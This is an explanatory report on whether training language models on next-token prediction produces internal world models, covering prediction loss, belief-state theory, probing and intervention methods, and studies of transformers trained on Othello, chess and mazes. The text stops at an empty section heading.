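# Whether scaling next-token prediction produces internal models that support reasoning and planning

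## What are next-token prediction, world models and planning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give higher probability to the words that actually come next. The resulting models can answer chemistry questions, write programs and draw up plans, although this first stage of training doesn't directly target these abilities. Researchers disagree about why the models have them. Some think a network that predicts text well enough acquires an internal model of the things the text describes, and can use it to reason and plan. Others think it learns rules that work on familiar material and fail when the task changes.

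### Tokens, layers and training

A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts. In ordinary text it is a word or part of a word, but researchers also train the same kind of model on chess moves, DNA bases and the amino acids of proteins. The model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. Given the context "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

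Most large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each token enters the stack as a list of numbers. Each layer changes these lists and passes them to the next layer. The numbers passing through the stack are called the model's activations. Within a layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second operation then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score for each possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the textbook's example, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The score for "all" is 1.2, so its probability is *e* to the power 1.2, which is 3.32, divided by the sum of 7.49, or 0.44.

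Training changes the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. In next-token prediction, the training program feeds the network a real text up to some point, looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually follows, and shifts every weight slightly to raise that probability. Then it moves one token further along the real text, whatever the network predicted. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can use enormous amounts. Dolma, an open collection of English text that Jurafsky and Martin describe, contains three trillion tokens.

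### The prediction loss

The quantity that training pushes down is the prediction loss. For a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln *p*

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0 at a probability of 1 and rises to 4.61 at 0.01, so a model has a large loss when it gives the correct token a very low probability. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5, it is (1.39 + 0.69) / 2 = 1.04.

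Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. It is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, here 2.83. It can also be calculated without logarithms. The model gave the two tokens together a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the inverse of that is 8. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root of 8, which is 2.83. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explain perplexity as a branching factor, the number of choices the model in effect has at each step. Perplexity would be 1 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1, and 50,000 for a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens.

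Lower is better on both scales, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on the number of tokens in a text, which makes it hard to compare models that split text into tokens differently. No one knows how low the loss on real text can go. It can't reach zero, because people don't write so predictably that each token follows with certainty from the ones before it.

### A state and a rule for changing it

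The loss measures how good the network's predictions are, regardless of how it makes them. The network might make them using a world model, which combines an internal representation of the state of some domain with a representation of how that state changes under events or actions.

A simple example is a three-by-three board with a wall on the centre square and a counter that starts in the bottom-left corner. The state is the square the counter stands on, one of eight. The rule is that each move shifts the counter one square left, right, up or down, provided that the square is free. A network learns to predict the next move from long lists of random moves, which don't record the counter's position. Exactly two moves are possible from every square, so a predictor that keeps track of the square can give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per move. A predictor that knows nothing about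 the position can do no better than 0.25 for each of the four directions, for a loss of 1.39. A predictor that looks only at the previous move can reach a loss of about 1.21, because a counter that has just moved right, for example, can always go back left. This is a crude case of a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training data without following the structure that produced them.

Real domains have larger states and less certain rules. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the rule as a probability distribution over the next state, given the present state and the action. In biochemistry, the state might be which molecules a cell contains, in what amounts and shapes, and the rule would cover the effects of adding a drug that blocks one enzyme. Zhu notes that authors apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and even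 systems that only choose actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, deliberately use a weak definition, under which a network has a world model if it represents the current state in a non-trivial way. They leave the effects of actions to future work.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. For example, a counter might start on the bottom middle square of a three-by-three grid, with the top-left corner as its goal. Going left first takes three moves (left, up, up), while going right first takes five (right, up, up, left, left). A planner works through both routes before moving the counter, then moves it left. In the general procedure that Zhu describes, an agent predicts the outcomes of several candidate sequences of actions, picks the sequence that ends nearest to the goal, carries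 out only its first action, and then plans again from what it observes.

### Four abilities that the debate merges

People arguing about whether a language model "has a world model" often fail to separate four abilities: representing the state, representing how it changes, using these representations to predict, and using them to choose actions. Evidence that a model has one of these abilities is not evidence that it has the next.

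A network may represent the current square and still lack a usable model of what an unplayed move would do. Zhu points out that models trained on passive records, without information about who did what, effectively average over the behaviour in those records, which makes them less useful for planning.

Prediction can succeed without either representation. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. On the three-by-three board, a table of all possible games would also reach the ideal loss of 0.69, but after twenty moves it would need more than a million entries, and it could not be used to predict a game even one move longer than those it lists.

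Predicting moves accurately is also different from choosing good ones. Even if the network trained on random moves tracks the counter flawlessly, it gives "left" and "right" 0.5 each when the counter is on the bottom middle square. It does this wherever the goal lies, because the moves in its training lists were not aimed at a goal. Something else has to use the goal to choose a move. Good choices do not prove planning either, because a system can learn by imitation that "left" tends to follow in such situations. Zhu cautions that a model may predict what an agent will see very accurately but miss the few features that matter for the agent's decisions, while a much coarser model that keeps those features serves the agent well.

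### Probes and interventions

Since behaviour alone leaves these questions open, researchers look at activations. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from a model's activations. For the board, a researcher would run the network on thousands of games, record the activations and the true square after each move, and train the probe to predict the square from the activations. If it predicts the right square in new games far more often than one time in eight, the activations carry information about the position. Researchers keep the probe simple, often just a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, because a powerful probe could work out the position by itself and would then reveal little about the network. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues describe the worrying possibility that one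 part of the activations contains the world model while the later layers read only the other part.

An intervention tests whether a network uses a supposed representation. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected. On the board, one would alter the activations that stand for "bottom middle" so that they stand for "top right". The network's two likely moves should then switch from left and right to left and down, even though the list of moves in its context is the same. Li and colleagues discuss a classic example from 2017, in which Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When they fixed this unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it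 wrote positive text. The unit therefore affected the sentiment of the output, but sentiment alone does not determine the next character. There is some dispute about how strict a probe or an intervention has to be to count as proof.

### Single passes, written steps and further training

An experiment on a language model can show different things depending on whether the model answers in a single pass or writes out a chain of thought first. In a single pass, the network runs once to produce one token. All the computation has to fit into a fixed number of layers, and any intermediate result exists only as activations. In a chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate reasoning as tokens, which become context for the tokens that follow. For example, a model asked for the first move towards the top-left corner might answer "left" at once, or it might first write that the left-hand route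 takes three moves and the right-hand one five. Writing out the steps makes the task easier, because each step is small and the text serves as memory, but a correct answer is then weaker evidence about what the network represents internally.

According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in November 2026 that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity at all. Perplexity is a measure of prediction loss, so two systems with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

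The other distinction is between stages of training. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token. In instruction tuning, they continue the same kind of training on examples of requests with good responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and the training program adjusts it according to how well they score. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or whether the solution to a mathematical problem was correct. Reinforcement learning rewards the result of a whole output, whereas prediction training rewards agreement with the next token of an existing text. The assistants that the public uses have gone through all of these stages, so when one of them plans well, that alone does not show which stage produced the ability.

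### The claim

The disputed claim is that training a network to predict the next token, at sufficient scale, makes it represent a domain's states, and how they change, accurately enough to reason and plan in that domain. Scale here means the amount of text, the number of weights and the amount of computation used in training.

The strong version of the claim is that a base model that is large enough and predicts well enough already has whatever it needs for reasoning and planning, and later training only draws it out. The weak version is that prediction supplies representations that reasoning and planning rely on, while reinforcement learning, written reasoning steps or outside tools may have to supply the rest.

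Some leading figures at OpenAI have come close to the strong form. Sutskever, a co-founder, has described text as "a projection of the world" from which a network learns a compressed, usable representation of the world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes the remark and describes the opposing view. Pachocki's OpenAI post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, presents pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities". His evidence is that new abilities appeared as the loss fell. This bears on what models can do, but leaves open whether they use a world model to do it.

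On the other side, the computer scientist Subbarao Khambampati attributes much of the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from a vast memorised store of training data. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. This contradicts the most ambitious version of the strong form but is compatible with the weak form. Only base models can confirm the strong form, whereas a model that has been through reinforcement learning can support the weak form if researchers can separate what it learned from prediction from what it learned later.

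## Why would predicting text require a model of the world behind it?

The strong form of the claim rests largely on an argument about the prediction task. Most text describes events in the world, such as experiments, conversations and crimes. To predict that text as well as possible, a network would therefore need to know how such events work.

### The argument from perfect prediction

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a blog post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that a network trained on human writing need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author can pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A predictor is given 10,403 first and has to factor it to find the 101. With large primes, factoring is vastly harder than multiplying,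 and Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to manage it. The example shows only that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

Predicting ordinary writing can also be harder than producing it. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, while a network predicting their paper has to foresee them. Predicting which mistake a person will make takes a good deal of knowledge about them, even though making the mistake takes no skill. Writers may also spend days on a passage that the network has to predict in a single pass per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", so the writers' ability does not limit the network's. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever likewise challenged the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance.

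Sutskever's best-known example comes from a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after the release of GPT-4, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Suppose there are eight suspects. A predictor that has learned only how such novels are phrased would expect a name but give each suspect a probability of 0.125, for a loss of 2.08. A predictor that works out the answer from the clues might give the right name 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Sutskever infers that the better a network predicts the next word, the better it understands the text. But better prediction need not come from following the clues, since a reader of many detective novels could also beat an even guess by betting on the least suspicious character.

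Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence and then answers, and someone puts the transcript online. To predict the answer accurately, a network has to predict the silent thinking, including how the professor understands the question and applies what they know. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a network able to predict a novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This if-then claim is sound, but it doesn't establish that any network can make such predictions. A network can remove much of the loss on the transcript by learning grammar and the way professors talk, and only the words that depend on the physics test whether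 it can reason about physics.

### An unpublished assay result

Suppose a new paper contains the words "at 10 micromolar, the compound reduced the enzyme's activity by", followed by a result nobody has published before. A predictor familiar with scientific prose can infer that a percentage comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over a hundred whole numbers, its loss is ln 100, or about 4.61. To do better, it needs information about the molecules, such as whether the compound fits the pocket where the enzyme's reaction takes place. If that information narrowed the answer to ten equally likely numbers, the loss would fall to about 2.30. Even a perfect chemist's loss would not reach zero, because measurements contain random error.

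In practice, much of this text is easier to predict. The abstract often gives the main result, so the network can copy the number when the results section repeats it. Researchers prefer to publish compounds that work, so a high percentage is a good guess for almost any compound. A molecule that differs by one atom from a well-known drug will usually behave like the drug. This last rule draws on a chemical regularity, but it fails when the one atom matters. The argument from perfect prediction applies fully only to results that no such rule predicts.

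### Belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives a precise account of what a perfect predictor must know, which the examples leave vague. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied it to transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They assume that a hidden process produces the tokens. At every step the process is in one of several states, emits a token and moves to its next state. A predictor sees only the tokens, so even if it knows exactly how the process works, it still has to infer the current state. The best it can do is assign a probability to each state, given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called the belief state.

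One of their examples is a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, such as 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. The process has three states, labelled by what comes next: "0", "1" or "random". A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If it then reads a 1, the process was either in state "1", which always produces a 1, or in state "random", which produces a 1 half the time. The first case has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and the second has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the process was in state "1" and 1/3 that it was in state "random". Since "random" follows "1" and "0" follows "random", the next position is "random" with probability 2/3 and "0" with probability 1/3. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

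Every further token calls for the same calculation:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the process emits token *x* while moving from the first to the second. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In world-model terms, the belief is an estimate of the current state and the tables are the rule for how states change. The table below shows the results for some short sequences.

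| Tokens read | Next position is "0" | Next position is "1" | Next position is "random" | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After 1 0 and after 0 1, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two beliefs are interchangeable for the next prediction. But if a 0 follows, they lead to different predictions. After 0 1 0, the random bit has just passed and the next token is certainly 0, while after 1 0 0 it is certainly 1. A predictor that had merged the two beliefs would have to give each token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while one that had kept them apart would have a loss of 0. Training on the next token alone can therefore lead a network to keep information that only matters later.

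A recurrent network carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Mathematically, it can predict as well as possible only if that summary distinguishes all pasts that have different futures. Shai and colleagues point out that the consequence for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction, so in principle it could recompute a distinction instead of storing it.

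The theory also limits what a model must represent to predict text. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, and they cannot be told apart by prediction. A perfect predictor needs to track only the distinctions that affect future tokens. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same idea independently, and some define a state entirely by what it predicts.

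### Belief states inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether training produces these beliefs by building Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The possible beliefs about Mess3 form an intricate fractal in the triangle, which gave the researchers a detailed prediction to check. They trained a small transformer on the sequences, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer for each input to the correct belief for that input. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone had not created the pattern.

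Each belief state in Mess3 has its own next-token probabilities, so the network might be representing only its forecast for the next token. The researchers therefore tested a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. The distances between beliefs in the activations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95. (R² measures how much of the variation a fit explains, and 1 is perfect.) The same comparison with next-token probabilities gave an R² of only 0.31. The researchers could read the beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

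These processes had at most five hidden states, and the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they could not tell whether the network used the beliefs. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the two-bits process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

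In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They generated 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes. They had invented 30 of these, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Each model had to work out the process from the letters in its context. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief encoded in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

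This is better evidence than probing alone, but Balcells and colleagues could not determine whether the theory's most interesting prediction holds, that belief information beyond the next-token odds influences later predictions. In the 0, 1, random example, that influence is the only reason to store the information. They had also selected processes with non-trivial beliefs on which the models predicted well. Even then, their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted the median process only about as accurately as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters.

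Evidence from ordinary text is more limited, because nobody knows the hidden process that produces the text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged as beliefs would be. Five of the 13 promising groups passed a test of whether the arrangement helped with prediction, and changing the activations also supported the belief interpretation for only one of those five.

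### A finite network with a small incentive

The argument from perfect prediction applies to a network at the lowest possible loss. Real networks have a limited number of weights and layers, and their training ends well short of that point. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one commenter objects that the minimum of a loss function tells us little about the loss a particular system can reach. Another replies that the post is about what training rewards, and that training still rewards better prediction after a network has passed human ability. The prime numbers illustrate both points, because training would reward a network for factoring but the network may not be able to learn to do it.

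How large the incentive is depends on how often the knowledge matters. Suppose that one token in 10,000 turns on biochemistry, and that understanding raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.69, a drop of 1.61. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the drop is

1.61 / 10,000 = 0.00016

The network could make the same gain by raising the probability of every correct token from 0.5 to 0.50008. A rule about punctuation that raised one token in a hundred from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the loss by 0.0018, eleven times as much. Shortcuts weaken the incentive further. If the rule that similar compounds behave alike already raises the biochemical token from 0.1 to 0.4, understanding the biochemistry only raises it from 0.4 to 0.5, which cuts the loss by 0.00002.

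These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a low average loss is weak evidence that a network has learned any one domain. Learning biochemistry could change a network's average loss only in the fourth decimal place. The losses that laboratories publish have the same limitation.

A small incentive may still be enough, however. If one token in 10,000 depends on biochemistry, a collection of three trillion tokens contains 300 million of them. Once a network has learned the common patterns, rare ones make up more of the remaining loss, and a larger network has more room to learn them. Limited room can also favour understanding over shortcuts, because one chemical principle may take up less of the network than thousands of separate rules. Sutskever made a similar argument in the conversation with Huang, saying that compressing data really well means extracting "all the hidden secrets"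 in it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network learns the principle or the separate rules.

Experiments with hidden processes show some of what finite networks do when they cannot reach the ideal. The belief after the tenth token depends on the belief after the ninth, but attention reads all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention starts from the prior odds and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for tokens further back. The result is a fractal that differs from the correct one, and the next layer brings it close to the true beliefs. The researchers could predict the form of this approximation from the network's architecture.

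More training brings a network closer to the ideal, up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps. Their prediction loss fell smoothly towards the optimum, and the beliefs that a probe read from their activations became steadily more accurate. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose and then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network was settling on a close approximation that it could express. The experiment scaled only the length of training and did not test whether the more accurate beliefs caused the better predictions.

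Networks may also simplify more than they need to. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained a network on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, with nothing in the data to show that there were five. Tracking all combinations of the processes' states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the best estimates of the five processes' states depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, the network still stayed close to the compact form. With more noise, it learned the compact form first and expanded later. This tendency to divide a process into its parts gives some support to the idea that networks learn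 the structure behind their data, but it also made the network's predictions worse than they could have been for a time.

### Form, meaning and "stochastic parrots"

Some critics object to the argument on grounds that would apply even to a perfect predictor. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relationship between linguistic form and something external to language (definitions repeated in Bender's 2024 slides). A text collection contains only form, so on this view a network trained only on text has no access to the things the words refer to.

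Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns of their messages so well that it can replace one of them without the other noticing. Then the remaining person is threatened by a bear and asks for help making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it doesn't know what to suggest.

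A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data based on how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. The paper was mainly about the costs and risks of ever larger models, but the label "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability) has since become shorthand for the view that language models understand nothing. The label combines a philosophical claim about meaning with an empirical claim about how the models work, and the evidence affects the two claims differently.

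The empirical claim is hard to square with the experiments on belief states. In the study by Balcells and colleagues, models received letter sequences from newly invented processes and estimated the processes' hidden states, which do not appear in the letters. Stitching together remembered sequences would not produce those estimates. However, a short rule based on the last few letters could account for much of the models' accuracy, and such a rule is closer to what the critics have in mind.

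In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that a model trained to predict the next token need not work like a table of which word follows which. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, he points out, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. The brain also seems to learn partly by predicting sensory input. As an example of what training can produce inside a language model, he cites research at Anthropic, which found that a Claude model predicts line breaks by representing its position in the line as a curve in six dimensions and rotating it. This refutes the claim that a next-token predictor can contain only word statistics, but it doesn't show that the predictor has a model of physics or chemistry, which Alexander only says is probable.

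Part of the dispute over meaning is about definitions. An essay in the journal Startwords notes that historians routinely find meaning in ruins, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. That answers the charge that text is meaningless without an intention behind it, but what readers find in a text is little evidence of what a network knows.

Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue, though they have never seen a colour. In his view, text conveys information about the visible world more slowly than images do, but with enough text a network can still learn a lot of it, and there is no fixed limit on what it can learn this way. Bender accepts that the contexts in which words appear give a clue to how similar their meanings are, but denies that this is anything like understanding.

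A network that captured the relations between compounds, enzymes and results could help someone plan an experiment, whether or not its words refer to anything in Bender and Koller's sense. Their octopus fails partly because it has read so little, and a larger archive might well include instructions for making a spear. A more serious problem for biochemistry is that some of these relations may never reach the text. Laboratories seldom publish failed experiments, and protocols leave out much of what a technician does by habit. If a fact about a molecule makes no difference to anything people write, predicting their writing perfectly doesn't require representing it.

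## What do transformers learn from the moves of a game?

The rules of a board game are fully known, unlike the process that produces ordinary text. A short program can compute the position and the legal moves at every turn, so researchers can check what they find inside a network against the right answer. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game by its starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after any move. A network that has learned a game from its moves alone should represent the board and follow both rules.

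### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold white discs, and D4 holds a black one, Black may play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns a square.

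In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was the 60 playable squares, and the model was not told that they formed a grid. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games, with a fifth held back for testing, and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves.

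On new games, the random-game version's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen. These rates count only the network's top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the random-game version gave to all illegal moves and found that it rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

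Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some trace of the moves. Probes with one extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7% on the model trained on random games and 9.4% on the model trained on championship games, but stayed above 25% on an untrained network.

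The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe in this study, because it has an extra layer, might be computing the board rather than reading it from the network. The comparison with the untrained network only partly addresses this concern, because training might just have led the network to store the moves in a form from which the probe can compute the board more easily.

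Editing the network's internal board is a stronger test. The researchers picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. The next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit through five successive layers. In the example above, changing D4 to white should make A4 illegal for black unless another line allows it, even though the list of moves is the same. The researchers then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They also tested 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have found the right moves by remembering games. On these boards, the average fell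 from 2.59 to 0.06.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that it represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

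A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is. To identify black discs, a probe would have to use the "mine" signal on black's turns and reverse it on white's. A linear probe can't do this because it computes a weighted sum with the same weights on every turn, but a probe with an extra layer can. The linear probes for black and white reached 75% accuracy, which fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time.

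Each property corresponds to a direction in the activations, so Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by addition. Adding the "mine" direction for a square gives the disc there to the player about to move, and adding "empty" erases it. The table shows the average number of errors, measured against the altered board.

| Change to the board | Source | Without the edit | With the edit |
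|---|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes colour, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour, by addition | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears, by addition | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network also represents which discs the latest move turned over, which is part of the rule for updating the board. When the researchers removed this "flipped" signal for one disc, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had not turned. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a smaller improvement than from directly changing the network's representation of the board. Cao and colleagues could also read from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke, but they did not test whether the network uses that information.

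The network can also predict moves without first working out the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network uses several methods side by side.

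In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. The training data matter more than the type of network. Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on the model trained on championship games, which raised the possibility that models learn a usable board only from huge collections of artificial games.

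### Chess games between people

Adam Karvonen suspected that the championship collection was too small. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), he trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

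Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, for 13 possibilities in all. They were right 99.6% of the time on the larger network, compared with 75% on an untrained one. Karvonen then edited the network's activations to remove a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from 41% to 92%. Without it, the network's moves were illegal mostly because it still moved the missing piece. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pieces, so it was less precise than the Othello edits.

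In human games, unlike random ones, players differ in skill. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so estimating a player's strength helps predict the next move. A linear probe on a network trained without the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

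This estimate also affects how well the network plays. The larger network had a win rate of 69.6% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, the rate fell to 16.7%. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, which suggests that the network was predicting weak moves to match. Karvonen took the difference between the average activations in strong and weak games and added it to the network's activations, which raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2%. The network therefore still had much of the ability it seemed to have lost. A network trained to predict moves can play below its ability because its task is to continue the game as the players probably would.

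### Adding a passage to a maze

In Othello and chess, the network has to infer the state from a history of moves. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) instead gave the network the state as text. Each sequence listed the passages between neighbouring squares of a maze in random order, then a start, a target and the path between them. The mazes had no loops, so only one path was correct. The two networks they examined solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

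In each network, attention in the first layer copied information about both ends of a passage to the semicolon that closed its entry in the list. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Unlike a probe, this method does not require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for. One network represented each passage with a single feature, while the other used two, which may explain why earlier edits based on linear probes had failed on networks of that kind.

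Switching on the feature for a missing passage could make a network take a route through that passage. Adding passages worked better than removing them. The network with two features per passage could not solve mazes with more passages than its training mazes had, but when the researchers added an extra passage through its activations instead of the text, it followed the new map in 35% of cases. So part of its failure on longer inputs came from processing the list of passages in the text rather than from using the map.

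### Causes and counterfactuals

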